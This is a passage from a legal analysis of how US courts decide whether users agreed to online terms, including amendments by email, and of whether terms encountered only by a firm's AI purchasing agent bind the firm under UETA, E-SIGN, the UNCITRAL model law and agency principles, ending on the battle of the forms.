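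The screen that asked for her email address had nearly the wording the court had recommended in *Berman*. It said that by clicking "Sign up with Facebook" or "Continue", the user agreed to the terms. But the sentence was in small grey type below the Facebook button. The Ninth Circuit majority found that the notice was not conspicuous, because someone who had just typed in an email address would press "Continue" and have no reason to read further down.

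On the screen that asked for her name, the notice was better placed, directly above the button. It read, "By signing up you agree to our Terms of Use and Privacy Policy." But the button was marked "Continue", and nothing on the screen explained that pressing it would sign her up. On the payment screen, "I agree to the Terms of Use and Privacy Policy" appeared above a button marked "Redeem now", but nothing explained that pressing the button meant agreeing. A question about gift cards appeared just above, so a customer might have thought "redeem" referred to a gift card.

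ClassPass argued that the whole sequence of screens made its meaning clear to any reasonable user. The majority replied that "three faulty notices do not equal a proper one", and that a court could not combine a notice on one screen with a click on another. The majority also found it ironic that a company advertising "no commitments" was claiming that its customer had committed herself to arbitration.

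Judge Bybee thought that any one of the screens was enough. On the email screen, the notice was in the same box as the buttons and centimetres away, and he reproduced screenshots from earlier cases to show that the court had approved similar designs. On the payment screen, he reasoned, a person who had just entered a card number could only expect "Redeem now" to complete the purchase. He feared that companies could no longer rely on the court's precedents and would fall back on clickwraps and scrollwraps. That might be good policy, he wrote, but it was for legislatures to decide.

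Judge Bybee's argument about the email screen is persuasive, because the wording there was right and the majority objected only to a short distance on the page. His argument about the payment screen is weaker. Chabolla must have known that she was buying a membership, but a person can know that without realizing that the same click accepts a separate document.

### JustAnswer and the pre-ticked box

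Less than two months later, the Ninth Circuit went further in *Godun v. JustAnswer LLC* (2025). JustAnswer connects people with experts who answer questions. The plaintiffs had paid $1 to $5 to ask a question, which under the company's terms enrolled them in a subscription costing $46 to $60 a month. The company had changed its payment page over time, so the judges examined several versions. One customer saw grey text on a grey background, and another saw more legible text that was small and too far from the button, so neither version gave conspicuous notice.

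Three other customers saw a page with a box already ticked beside a statement that began "I agree". They finished signing up by pressing "Connect now". The court did not decide whether this notice was conspicuous, because the page never explained which act would count as agreement, for example by stating that clicking "Connect now" meant accepting the terms. "Even strongly implicit advisement isn't enough," the court wrote. The company must state which actions will signal assent. The context of the transaction can help to show notice, but it cannot replace that statement.

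The pre-ticked box did not help JustAnswer because the customers hadn't ticked it themselves. It was also unclear whether they could untick it. In a footnote, the judges said they might have reached a different result if the site had asked customers to tick the box, since that would have made it a clickwrap. On this approach, a tick counts as agreement only when the user makes it.

A company may also have to prove that the user had to tick a box. Goldman's *If You Don't Keep Good Records, Don't Be Surprised* describes a 2026 case against PayPal over terms for its Honey service. The sign-up page had one box for the terms and another, probably optional, for news and offers by email. PayPal produced a screenshot but could not show that users had to tick the box for the terms, and the court refused to order arbitration.

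Judge Nelson wrote the court's opinion in *Godun* and a separate one arguing that the precedent it applied was wrong. He pointed out that under ordinary contract law, people can agree through a deliberate act if they know, or ought to know, that the other side may take it as agreement, even if nobody tells them so. He accused his court of coming very close to demanding "magic words". He preferred the Second Circuit's approach in *Edmundson v. Klarna* (2023), where it enforced an "I agree" notice that had no "by clicking" clause. He accepted that the stricter rule has the advantage of being clear.

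The strict rule is easier to defend if we consider what "ought to know" means online. A person who signs a paper contract almost always realises it. But people click through pages all day, mostly without accepting anything. A company can easily make sure the user has reason to know that a particular click accepts terms by putting a sentence beside the button. Judge Nelson's objection is stronger when the context already makes this obvious, and a court applying the strict rule can't take that into account.

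### Similar wording, opposite results

A month before *Godun*, the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Maryland and neighbouring states, ruled for a company with a worse notice. On its payment page, CuriosityStream, a documentary streaming service, had subscribers agree only "that you've read our Terms of Use", above a button marked "Sign up now". The trial judge had held that customers had notice of the terms but no notice that clicking would accept them.

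Two of the three appeal judges disagreed. They reasoned that a visible link puts a user on notice of whatever the linked terms contain, even if the user never opens them. The first page of CuriosityStream's terms said in capital letters that registering with the site meant agreeing to them, so the customers had notice that they were accepting the terms when they registered by pressing "Sign up now".

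Judge Wilkinson dissented, writing that people normally read information and agree to contracts, and this page asked customers only to confirm that they had read something. The page also grouped the terms with a privacy policy, which is ordinarily not a contract. CuriosityStream could easily have asked its customers to "agree", while millions of customers would find it much harder to work out whether they were entering a contract.

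The majority's reasoning is close to circular. The majority treated the customer as having read the terms because a link to them was visible, but the customer could learn that registering meant acceptance only by opening them. In *Godun*, by contrast, the explanation that pressing the button meant acceptance had to accompany the button.

Even courts bound by the Ninth Circuit's decisions do not always reach the same results. In April 2026 ClassPass won *Blackburn v. ClassPass USA LLC*, a Northern District of California case about expired credits. Lindsey Blackburn had joined through Facebook in 2019 and rejoined in December 2023. The 2023 checkout screen had two payment buttons beneath a notice that clicking "the button below" meant agreeing to the terms. She argued that "the button" was ambiguous, but Judge Orrick rejected this because a customer could press only one of the two.

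That screen meets the rule in *Godun*, but the 2019 screen is harder to reconcile with the appeals court's decisions. Its notice read, "If you sign up through Facebook, you agree", and its button read "Continue with Facebook". In Katherine Chabolla's case, a mismatch between "signing up" and "Continue" had defeated the claim that she agreed. Judge Orrick distinguished that case because Blackburn's screen had the heading "Sign Up" and because she had created an account. He also called assent "something of a nonissue" once notice was conspicuous, whereas *Godun* treats it as a separate question. Goldman, in *Remember When the Ninth Circuit Rejected Classpass’ TOS Formation*, wrote that the judge seemed to be "living in the past".

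Other rulings in 2026 were just as mixed. In July, another judge of the same California court found a laser clinic's notice conspicuous but refused to enforce its terms because the page did not state that clicking meant agreeing, according to the National Law Review's *"Get More Info" Is Not an Agreement* (2026). Two weeks later, the court enforced the terms of the property site Redfin, according to Sandberg's *The Power of Clicking Continue* (2026). Proskauer's *Online Contract Formation Turns on Design and Context* (2026) describes a dispute over calls from Rocket Mortgage. A Michigan judge criticised a site's small font and muted text, but the Sixth Circuit, also applying California law, found the notice conspicuous and the clicks sufficient.

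The Ninth Circuit returned to the subject on 31 August 2026 in *Schlueter-Beckner v. SimpliSafe, Inc*, an unpublished ruling about a home-security company. At checkout, a warning that the site would save the customer's card details was larger and more colourful than the grey notice about the terms. The judges took this as evidence that SimpliSafe knew how to attract attention when it wanted to. On a later form, customers agreed to terms "by submitting this number", but the button read "Next", so a customer might reasonably have thought that the number would not be submitted until the end of the process. The heading also described the terms as a consent to communications, so a customer could have missed that they covered anything else. The ruling confirms that the strict approach to buttons still applies after *Blackburn*, but it concerns customers agreeing to terms for the first time, not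 changes to terms they had already accepted.

### When the terms change

A company that wants to change its terms often emails its customers and treats continued use as acceptance. European consumer law limits this practice. American courts mostly apply the same two-part test, although some also scrutinize the clauses that companies rely on to make changes. *Fourth Circuit Upholds TOS Formation Despite a Bad Call-to-Action* (Goldman, 2025) reports that the Fourth Circuit struck down clauses allowing unilateral amendment in the same week that it ruled for CuriosityStream. Continued use is weaker evidence of agreement than signing up, because an existing customer has a reason to use the service whether or not they accept the new terms.

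The company must first prove what it sent. Drickey Jackson, who delivered parcels in his own car for Amazon Flex, sued Amazon over alleged monitoring of drivers' private Facebook groups. Under the 2016 terms, drivers who kept working after receiving notice of a change accepted it. Amazon said in a court filing that it had emailed new terms to drivers in 2019, but it did not produce or describe the email or show that Jackson had received it. The Ninth Circuit held that without this evidence it could not treat his continued work as agreement. It contrasted two earlier cases in which the notices were in evidence. Uber had set out its new terms in an email and told users that continued use meant agreement, and Facebook had added a notification to each user's news feed.

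Amazon also pointed to a clause that made drivers responsible for checking the terms regularly. The court said this "stands the law's notice requirement on its head". It cited the new Restatement on consumer contracts, which requires that consumers receive reasonable notice of a proposed change and a reasonable chance to reject it, so a general warning that terms may change is not enough.

The result depended on the evidence. In *Jennifer Miller v. Amazon.com, Inc* (2023), the Ninth Circuit described most of a group of drivers as having accepted the 2019 terms by working or using the app after an email that October. Amazon still could not enforce the arbitration clause, for other reasons.

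### Two users who did not read the email

In the Ninth Circuit case *Ireland-Gordy v. Tile, Inc* (2026), two women, Melissa Broad and a plaintiff identified as Jane Doe, alleged that stalkers had used Tile's tracking devices to follow them. Both had accepted earlier versions of Tile's terms. In October 2023 Tile emailed all account holders to tell them that anyone who used the app on or after 26 November would be agreeing to new terms. The email was headed "Updated Terms of Service and Privacy Policy" and linked to the new terms in bold blue text.

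Broad found the email in her spam folder in January 2024, when she went looking for it. Doe never knew about it. Both used the app after the deadline. Doe downloaded it in March 2024 to look for a tracker she believed her stalker was using, and Broad opened it to check that she was not sharing her location.

In its March 2026 ruling, the court first considered whether the two women had notice of the terms. Two factors favoured Tile. The women had given Tile their email addresses when they registered, so they should have expected updates there, and the email was clear, with a link that was easy to see. A third factor weighed against Tile, because it had sent no other notice, although it could have shown users a pop-up the next time they opened the app. The court concluded that both women were on inquiry notice. It then held that opening and using the app was an unambiguous act of assent, because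 the email had told users that doing so would count as agreement. It added that a mass email would not be enough notice in every case.

Tile had failed to argue in the lower court that Broad agreed by viewing the email, so the judges ignored the fact that she had found it and treated her as someone who ought to have known about the new terms. In its earlier terms, Tile had also promised not to enforce material changes to the arbitration section "unless you expressly agree to them". The judges thought that using the app after such a specific notice was express agreement. That reading leaves little of the ordinary meaning of "expressly", particularly for Doe, who did not know there was anything to agree to.

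Goldman, in *Ninth Circuit Allows TOS Amendment by Email*, objects that the judges never distinguished changing a contract from forming one, and that they ignored the earlier terms' rules for how Tile could make changes. Goldman also calls the judges' counting of factors new and dubious, and asks whether people are now on notice of everything in their spam folders. Email systems sometimes block messages entirely, and the judges don't explain whether a user would be on notice of an email that never arrived.

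### An employee who did not open four emails

Five months later, three other Ninth Circuit judges decided *Rickes v. Thermo Fisher Scientific, Inc.* (2026). Scott Rickes had sued his employer for age discrimination. In 2019, Thermo Fisher had sent four emails to his work address about a new arbitration agreement, which gave employees 45 days to opt out. He did not opt out, and he kept working. The company's records did not show that he had opened the emails or clicked the link. He said he received a lot of work email and had never seen the agreement before the lawsuit.

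The judges held that Rickes had not agreed. They wrote that under California law "silence alone does not constitute assent", and that staying in the job after failing to opt out was not enough to show agreement. They distinguished cases in which employees had signed an acknowledgment, had undisputedly received and reviewed the agreement, or had accepted arbitration as a condition of employment. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2026) emphasises that Thermo Fisher's records proved delivery but not viewing.

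### Does the line between conduct and silence explain both results?

The difference between the two cases cannot simply be that Tile's users acted and Rickes did not. That distinction fits the language of the rulings, since Tile's users opened an app and Rickes failed to reply. But going to work is also conduct, and Rickes must have done it many times after the 45 days ran out.

A better explanation is that continuing to use the app was stronger evidence of acceptance than staying in the job. Tile's email treated any further use of the app as acceptance, so a user who read it and objected had to stop using the app. An employee who objected to arbitration could opt out and, presumably, keep working, so staying in the job was equally consistent with accepting and refusing. Indiana's highest court reasoned the same way in *Land*, where customers who opted out could keep using their accounts.

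This explains why continued employment did not count as agreement, but it does not fully justify the result in *Tile*. Opening the app distinguishes people who accept from people who refuse only if they know they have a choice. Doe did not know, so the result depends on the finding that she should have known. The judges based that finding largely on her having registered an email address, yet an employee has at least as much reason to expect important messages at a work address. If one unopened email was enough to put Doe on notice, it is hard to see why four would not have been enough for Rickes. The judges in *Rickes* did not address this, because they decided the case on assent.

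It may also matter that the two women already had contracts with Tile that included arbitration clauses, whereas Thermo Fisher was asking for a new agreement. In *Rickes*, the Ninth Circuit distinguished a case in which an employee had signed a contract authorising later changes to the employer's dispute programme. But *Tile* did not rely on any such clause, and neither ruling is binding precedent, so later courts are free to follow either.

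Proof that a customer opened an email about new terms would not settle whether they agreed to them. Even opening the terms may not show agreement, since a customer has to do that to decide whether to reject them. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Binding Former Subscribers to Terms of Service* (2024) describes a case in which WarnerMedia's customers undisputedly had notice of new terms and had clicked through to them on the HBO Max site. The court still found no assent, partly because the visits came before the terms took effect.

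### Silence that did bind a user

*Photobucket's Attempted TOS Amendment Mostly Fails* (Goldman, 2026) describes a ruling by a federal judge in Colorado, a week after *Tile*, that the distinction between conduct and silence cannot explain. Photobucket, a photo-hosting site that most of its users had abandoned, introduced new terms in 2024 that included an arbitration clause and a policy on using biometric data from users' photos. Three of the plaintiffs had accounts, but none of them had used the site since 2014.

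The judge held that Pierce, who last logged in during 2014, had not accepted the new terms. His original terms treated "continued use" as acceptance of changes, and the judge did not count leaving old photos on a server as use. The judge reached the same conclusion about another user. But the judge held Niki Hughes, who last logged in no later than 2011, to the new terms because she did not opt out within 45 days. Her 2006 terms had advised her to check the site periodically for changes.

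Goldman found no convincing difference between Hughes and Pierce, whose terms had contained similar advice. Hughes admitted receiving emails about the changes but had not paid attention to them. California law governed her contract, and the judge relied on a duty to keep checking the terms. Such a duty conflicts with the Ninth Circuit's reading of California law in Jackson's case. A ruling on Safeway's rewards programme is closer to the general trend. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Addition of Arbitration Provision To Terms Not Binding Without Consumer's Clear Agreement* (2025), the supermarket emailed members new terms with an arbitration clause and 30 days to opt out, and a federal court refused to enforce the clause.

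### The supplier's portal

In our running example, the supplier's message resembles Thermo Fisher's emails, because failing to object was supposed to count as acceptance. The supplier would have a stronger case if it had written that any order placed through its portal after Friday would be at the new price, and had repeated this beside the "Place order" button. The purchasing agent would then accept by ordering, and a firm that rejected the price could stop ordering. Even so, an order placed while the old price still applied would not show which price the firm had accepted.

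A court might also expect more care from a firm than from a gym customer. The "reasonably prudent Internet user" in these cases is a person looking at a screen, who may miss grey text below a button or misunderstand the word "Continue". If an AI agent places the order, no person may be looking at the screen, and the agent may process the grey text as easily as any other text.

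## Is a person bound by terms that only their AI agent met?

Terms that only an AI agent has encountered can bind its principal, but only if the law treats what the agent did as the principal's own act and that act amounts to assent. The first condition, attribution, is usually easier to meet than the second.

In the ClassPass case, nobody doubted that Katherine Chabolla had pressed "Continue" herself, yet the court found that she had not agreed to the terms. If her AI agent had pressed the button, the click would have been attributed to her, but the page would have been just as unclear. Conversely, if a stranger takes control of a firm's agent and makes it press a clearly marked "I agree" button, the click is a standard sign of assent, but the firm can argue that it was not the firm's click.

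Attributing an AI agent's conduct to a firm does even less to bind the firm when the agent is silent. If the law treats the purchasing agent's failure to answer the supplier's 48-hour notice as the firm's own, the firm is like someone who ignored a letter, which contract law does not normally count as acceptance.

### What the American statutes settle

The main American rule comes from the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (UETA), a 1999 model statute by the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws that nearly every state has adopted. Section 14, reproduced in the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *Automated Transactions*, allows two electronic agents to form a contract by interacting, "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" their actions or the resulting terms. A person can also form a contract with an electronic agent, for example by freely doing something they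 have reason to know will cause the agent to complete the deal. Under the section, the ordinary law governing the contract determines its terms.

Section 14 therefore prevents a firm from escaping a contract just because no human knew that two programs were making it. But the section provides only that a contract "may be formed" in this way, and a court still has to decide whether one was. NCLC's *Challenging Electronic Assent*, a guide from an American consumer law centre, explains that under UETA an electronic act counts as assent only if it is logically associated with the agreement and done with intent to agree.

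A firm that uses an agent to buy parts clearly intends the purchases. It is less clear that the firm intends to accept an arbitration clause deep in the supplier's terms, although the firm can expect the supplier's portal to have some terms.

Congress passed a similar rule in June 2000 in E-SIGN, the federal statute on electronic signatures. A court may not refuse to enforce a contract solely because electronic agents helped to form it, as long as their action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". TinyFish, a company that builds web agents, points out that the statute does not define what makes a machine's action attributable. The statute also leaves assent to state law.

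Both statutes describe agents that do something. Section 14 depends on an interaction, and E-SIGN defines an electronic agent as a system that acts or responds without a person reviewing it at the time. An agent that crashed before it read the supplier's notice did none of these things. The supplier could argue that receiving a message is part of an interaction, but section 14 would then excuse only the lack of human awareness. The supplier would still need a rule of contract law that makes silence an acceptance.

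### The UN model law

UNCITRAL adopted its Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024. It has no force until a country enacts it, but it deals with attribution in more detail than the American statutes. Under article 7 (UNCITRAL, 2025), the parties to a contract can agree on a procedure for deciding to whom an automated system's actions are attributed. If they have not, an action is attributed to the person who uses the system to carry it out.

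UNCITRAL wants courts to look for the person with the strongest link to a system's action, considering who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. That person need not know about each step the system takes. So if a firm uses an agent to buy parts, and a software company built that agent on a third company's AI model, the purchases would ordinarily be the firm's, even if the result was unexpected.

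Article 7 identifies the person behind the system's output but does not determine what the output means in law. The drafters considered adding a rule on state of mind, under which a party's intention might have been inferred from the design of its system and the circumstances of its use. They left this to judges because the legal requirements vary so much.

Under article 8, an optional provision, the other side cannot rely on an automated action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other side knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it. The article covers programming errors, transmission errors and outside interference, as well as systems that work as designed but produce something unforeseen. A firm could use it to deny that a contract exists or that it includes a particular term. Suppose the purchasing agent, which has always ordered about 200 parts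 a month, orders 200,000. The firm's surprise alone would not be enough, but the supplier has seen the earlier orders and should suspect a mistake.

The model law's effect on silence depends on what counts as an "action". UNCITRAL defines the word broadly, as any operation by the system on which a party may wish to rely. A supplier may well wish to rely on silence, but a crashed agent has performed no operation. The case is less clear if the agent read the notice, compared prices and ended the task without replying. UNCITRAL counts the "outcome of a decision-making process" as an action, and a choice not to reply could fit that description. But it also explains that article 8 is about the output a system generates, not its individual operations, and an agent that doesn't communicate its conclusion has given the supplier no output.

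A broad reading, which treats silence as an action, would not always favour the supplier. The agent's silence would be attributed to the firm even if the firm did not expect it. But in a country that had enacted article 8, the firm could reply that the supplier should have known something was wrong, for example because the agent had answered every earlier message within seconds. On a narrow reading, neither article would apply and the ordinary law on silence would decide the case.

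The firm may still be liable for its agent's inaction if it already had a duty to respond. Under article 10, a party cannot excuse a failure to comply with the law solely by pointing to its use of an automated system, and UNCITRAL intends this to cover breach of a binding contract. If the firm had promised to answer every renewal notice within 48 hours, a crash would not in itself excuse its failure to answer, though breaking that promise is different from agreeing to the new price.

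Firms can reduce the uncertainty by settling these points beforehand. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026) are working with UNCITRAL to draft clauses for this purpose in *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*. The European Law Institute has not yet approved their May 2026 working draft.

### Whose knowledge counts when programs trade?

Contract law often depends on what a party knew, and a program's owner may know nothing about a deal when the program makes it. Singapore's Court of Appeal faced this problem in *Quoine v B2C2*. B2C2, a trading firm, had programmed its software to offer the cryptocurrency ether at 10 bitcoin each when market data ran short. In April 2017 a fault at the exchange, Quoine, removed most other offers. The exchange's software then bought ether at about 250 times the market price for two customers who had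 traded with borrowed money. Quoine reversed the trades, and B2C2 sued.

Quoine argued that the trades were void for mistake. Under the rule it relied on, a contract fails if one side was mistaken about a fundamental term and the other side knew. A majority of four judges upheld the ruling against Quoine, according to Fountain Court's *Major judgment in cryptocurrency case handed down by Singapore Court of Appeal* (2020). The customers' mistake was about how the platform would behave, which was not a term of the contracts, and B2C2 did not have the necessary knowledge.

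To reach that second conclusion, the majority had to decide whose knowledge mattered. They looked at what B2C2's programmer had known, because both programs were deterministic, meaning that the same input always produced the same output. They asked whether he had realised, or should have realised, that only someone making a mistake would accept his prices, and whether he had set out to exploit that. They found that he had not, and that he had chosen the prices mainly to keep the software running and to protect B2C2 against unexpected events. Lord Mance, the fifth judge, dissented. He would have asked whether an honest and reasonable trader, on learning of the trades, would have seen at once that they resulted from a fundamental error.

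The majority in *Quoine* counted anything the programmer learned up to the moment of the trades, because otherwise someone could discover a mistake and leave the program running to profit from it. This rule could matter when an agent is silent. *Quoine* concerned mistake rather than acceptance, but under the Restatement, what a party had reason to know also matters when its failure to act might look like agreement. Suppose an engineer at the purchasing firm sees after 20 hours that the agent has stopped and that supplier notices are piling up, and does nothing. The firm would then find it harder to call its silence an accident.

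The court's approach is less useful for agents built on AI models, which can respond differently to the same input. *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* discusses whose mental state should count when such a system makes a contract with no human involved. The company that trained the model did not know that the firm using the agent existed, and the company that built the purchasing software did not know about the supplier. The employee who wrote the agent's instructions is the most natural choice because that person knew what the firm wanted, but the employee may never have imagined the disputed clause.

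### A program that keeps receiving the same terms

An older American case, the Second Circuit's *Register.com, Inc. v. Verio, Inc.* (2004), deals with notice that reaches a company through its software. Verio, which sold website services, used a program to query Register.com's database every day for the contact details of people who had just registered domain names. Each reply came with a notice that by submitting a query, the user agreed not to use the data for certain kinds of mass marketing. Verio objected that it could not have agreed, because the notice always arrived after it had submitted the query and received the data.

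The court accepted that this argument might have worked for a single query, or a few. But Verio's program sent many queries a day, and Verio admitted that it knew the terms. The judges compared Verio to a visitor who bites into an apple at a roadside stand and then sees, on the way out, a sign asking for 50 cents. The visitor may owe nothing for that apple, but someone who comes back several times a day cannot keep eating for free just because the sign is visible only from the exit. It did not help Verio that it had never clicked "I agree" and said it had rejected the terms, because it had knowingly taken a benefit that Register.com offered only on those terms.

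People at Verio knew about the restrictions, since Register.com had complained in writing and Verio conceded that it understood them. So although the court described each automated reply as giving Verio notice, it did not have to decide whether text that reaches only a program is enough notice. The case was at an early stage, and the court held only that Register.com was likely to win its contract claim. Judge Parker, who died before the ruling, had drafted an opinion doubting that the two companies had formed a contract, and his colleagues published it as an appendix.

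A supplier could use the case against a firm whose agent checks the supplier's portal hundreds of times a day and receives the same notice of a price rise each time. If a manager has seen the notice and the agent keeps ordering, the firm is in much the same position as Verio. If the agent receives the notice but stops ordering, the ruling doesn't help the supplier, because it relied on Verio continuing to take the data.

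### Does a copied page give notice?

If no manager has seen the notice, the supplier needs to show that the agent's copy of it is enough. *Putting GenAI on Notice* (Atkinson, 2025) makes that argument about scrapers, programs that copy websites, often to collect training data for AI models. Atkinson reasons that a bot cannot consent to represent anyone, so it is a tool rather than an agent in the legal sense. The company that deploys it is therefore responsible for what it does, as a construction worker is responsible for what a hammer hits. Since a person who visits a page of terms has actual notice of them, even without understanding them, Atkinson concludes that a company whose bot copies the page has actual notice too.

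On this view, it doesn't matter whether the link to the terms was easy to see, because the bot has already reached them. A company also can't escape the terms by programming its bot to skip such pages, since the company must know they exist to avoid them. Atkinson calls any other result "GenAI exceptionalism", because a company could then use software to avoid terms that would bind a human visitor. He would make an exception for nonprofits that mainly do scientific research.

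But the comparison with a tool shows only that the copying is the company's act. Atkinson also needs to show that the company knows what the copy contains. A firm that photographs every page in a library has all of the text, but we would not normally say that it knows about a notice on page 312 of one book. The four emails about arbitration that reached Scott Rickes's work address did not bind him, although the court decided that case on assent, not notice.

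Another difficulty is that a scraper may copy a site's terms only after taking everything else, which puts its owner in the position of the visitor who has just eaten the first apple. Atkinson's argument is more convincing when the scraper returns the next day.

The argument that a firm had reason to know the terms its agent opened is more convincing for a purchasing agent than for a scraper. A scraper stores pages that nobody may ever examine, whereas a purchasing agent reads a page to decide what to do next. Few human buyers would read every clause of a 40-page document, but the agent can do so in seconds, and the firm can instruct it to stop if it finds a price rise or an arbitration clause. When checking the terms takes so little effort, it is reasonable to hold that the firm had reason to know what they contained.

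A log containing the full text of the terms is weaker evidence than proof of actual notice, because AI models can overlook a clause in a long document and the log does not show that the clause affected the agent's output. The supplier has much better evidence if the agent wrote "includes mandatory arbitration" in its notes and then placed the order, but it must still show an act of assent.

### What is conspicuous to software?

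Courts assume a human reader when they test whether notice of terms is conspicuous, but AI agents read pages in several ways. Some work from screenshots, while others read the page's code or a simplified list of its text and buttons. An agent that reads code has no trouble with small grey type, but it could miss a large banner if the site's designer made it as a picture without a text description. An agent that sees a link to the terms knows that terms exist, but it does not have their text until it opens the link.

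Sellers could also put terms in parts of a page's code that browsers do not display, where only software would find them. If this counted as notice, a seller could bind buyers to terms that no person using the site could see. A well-designed agent may ignore hidden text anyway, because attackers use it to plant instructions. A fairer test would require the seller both to show the terms on the screen and to include them in the text that software ordinarily reads.

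Atkinson would "virtually" eliminate the requirement of conspicuousness when a bot copies the terms. If the bot never visits the terms, he would return to inquiry notice, so a court would again have to decide what a reasonable visitor would have noticed. Some copyright scholars defend AI training on the ground that software does not take in the expression in the works it copies. Atkinson points out that an AI company could use the same reasoning to argue that even a flashing banner in capital letters gave its bot no notice. He thinks courts should reject this argument, but that doing so may weaken the copyright defence.

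The rules on wording are easier to apply to software than the rules on layout. In the JustAnswer case, the Ninth Circuit required the page to state which act would count as agreement. A sentence such as "By clicking 'Place order', you agree to these terms" gives a program the same information as it gives a person, wherever it appears on the page. The supplier can easily add the sentence, and the firm can instruct its agent to look for it.

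### Tool, agent or authorised buyer

The view that an AI agent is only a tool has support beyond Atkinson. UNCITRAL describes automated systems as tools with no independent will, and the Ninth Circuit used similar language in *Amazon v. Perplexity* on 4 August 2026. Perplexity's Comet Assistant visits Amazon when users tell it to. Amazon sued Perplexity under the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and a similar California law, and won a preliminary injunction from a trial judge. The appeals court reversed that decision (McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). It reasoned that the Assistant was "a tool, not a person", so the user, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's computers.

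The case decided a question of computer-access law, not whether anyone had agreed to a contract. The judges limited their holding to the meaning of "access" on the facts before them, and noted that there was "little to no existing caselaw" on how to assign responsibility for AI agents. Still, if the user is the one who visits a site, it is easy to conclude that the user is also the one who clicks "I agree" there.

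In a footnote, the court added that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service for users. Goldman, commenting on the case alongside McCarthy, warns that users could therefore face claims themselves. He also expects courts to examine how much an AI company does to help, since at some undefined point the company could become the legally responsible actor. The footnote helps Amazon most against customers who accepted its terms themselves when they opened an account. It does not settle whether a person is bound by terms that only their agent has seen.

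Agency law offers another model, and Desai and Riedl look to its rules for human agents as a way to control AI agents. A human agent's acts bind the principal if the principal authorised them or led the other side to believe they were authorised. The law also generally treats the principal as knowing what the agent learns in the course of its duties. If that rule applied to software by analogy, the firm would be treated as knowing what its agent had read, which is the step missing from Atkinson's argument.

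The analogy also limits what an agent can bind a firm to. A supplier that has dealt with a firm's purchasing agent only on repeat orders has little reason to believe that the agent may sign a five-year exclusive contract. On the tool view, the click is the firm's own whatever the agent's instructions were, so the firm would need a defence such as mistake or article 8. The main weakness of the analogy is that human agents have a duty to pass on what they learn, whereas software reports only what someone has set it up to report. But the firm chooses the setup, so it seems fair for it to bear the risk that its agent reports too little.

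A stricter approach would bind the principal only if they had expressly authorised the agent to accept terms, not just to buy. Zambia's *Electronic Communications and Transactions (2009)* statute took a milder step in this direction. Someone who dealt with an electronic agent was not bound by the terms unless a human representative could have reviewed them before the agreement. The statute required only an opportunity to review, so a supplier could have met this requirement by making the terms available to the buyer's staff in time.

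Requiring an agent to have express authority to accept terms would protect a person who asked it for concert tickets and never thought about arbitration. But a human assistant sent to buy the tickets would have implied authority to accept the usual conditions, because nobody can buy them otherwise. Users would also probably grant blanket permission when they installed the agent, which would remove the protection. It would make more sense to require express authority, or the person's later approval, only for unusual or onerous terms.

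Under none of these approaches is the firm's failure to answer the renewal notice enough by itself to count as acceptance. On the tool view, the firm's equipment received a message and the firm did not reply. On the agency view, the firm may count as knowing about the new price even though no employee does. That knowledge helps the supplier only if another rule, such as the one on past dealings, required the firm to object. Under a requirement of express authority, the supplier would have to show that the agent's mandate allowed it to accept price rises by staying silent.

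## Whose terms govern when two agents exchange conflicting forms?

If two firms trade on conflicting standard forms, an English court will usually apply the terms of whichever firm sent the last form. An American court will usually strike out the terms that conflict and fill the gaps from statute. Courts applying the UN sales convention have taken both approaches.

In what lawyers call the "battle of the forms", a buyer sends a purchase order with its own conditions, and the seller replies with an acknowledgement that carries different ones. Neither objects, the seller ships the goods and the buyer pays. Unlike the purchasing agent that left the renewal notice unanswered, both firms sent messages and performed, so they plainly have a contract. But each was silent about the other's conditions.

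Suppose a manufacturer's AI agent orders 1,000 sensors at $20 each on the manufacturer's standard terms, which mention neither arbitration nor a limit on damages. The seller's agent acknowledges the order at the same price and quantity, but on terms that cap the seller's liability at the price paid and send all disputes to arbitration. Neither agent objects. The manufacturer pays for the sensors and installs them in its products, but the sensors fail, causing $90,000 of loss. If the cap is part of the contract, the manufacturer can recover at most $20,000. Otherwise, it can claim the full $90,000, as long as the seller had reason to foresee losses of that kind.

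### The last form sent

Under the older mirror-image rule, an acceptance must match the offer exactly. A reply that changes any term rejects the offer and makes a counter-offer. If the other side then goes ahead, for example by taking delivery, it accepts the counter-offer by its conduct. The terms of the last form sent therefore govern the contract, and these are usually the seller's.

The buyer won in the leading English case, the Court of Appeal's *Butler Machine Tool Company Ltd v Ex-Cell-O Corporation (England) Ltd* (1977). Butler offered to sell a machine tool for £75,535 on terms that let it raise the price if its costs went up. Those terms were to "prevail" over any in the buyer's order. Ex-Cell-O ordered the machine on its own terms, which had no price increase clause. Butler signed the order's tear-off slip accepting Ex-Cell-O's terms and returned it with a letter that referred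 to its original quotation. It later demanded another £2,892 under its price increase clause.

The judges held that the order was a counter-offer and that Butler had accepted it by returning the slip. The letter's reference to the quotation only identified the machine and its price. Butler's statement that its terms would prevail had no effect, because the counter-offer had ended the offer that contained it.

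Lord Denning agreed with the result but thought this analysis out of date in many cases, and preferred to look at all the documents together. Solicitors Journal's *Whose terms prevail?* quotes his observation that the winner is sometimes "the man who fires the last shot" and sometimes the one who "gets the blow in first". English courts have mostly kept to the last-shot rule. In the High Court's *Tullow Ghana Limited v Vallourec Oil and Gas France S.A.S* (2025), Nigel Cooper restated it as the usual rule, which applies unless the evidence shows that both sides intended something else.

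Under this rule, the manufacturer's claim for the sensors is capped at $20,000. The seller's acknowledgement was a counter-offer, and the manufacturer accepted it by taking delivery. The purchasing agent's silence was not acceptance, but it left the acknowledgement as the last form. In a domestic sale, the manufacturer could still argue that the cap is unreasonable under the English statute on unfair contract terms.

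The rule makes the outcome predictable, but the order in which two firms send their paperwork is weak evidence of what either wanted. LexisNexis' *The Battle of the Forms Demystified* calls the result "as unjust as it was arbitrary", and adds that the American drafters who tried to fix it may have made matters worse.

### Section 2-207, step by step

Their solution was section 2-207 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model statute on commercial dealings that the American states have adopted with small variations. It covers sales of goods. A court can apply the text in the New York State Senate's *Additional Terms in Acceptance or Confirmation* (2014) much as a program would, by working through six questions:

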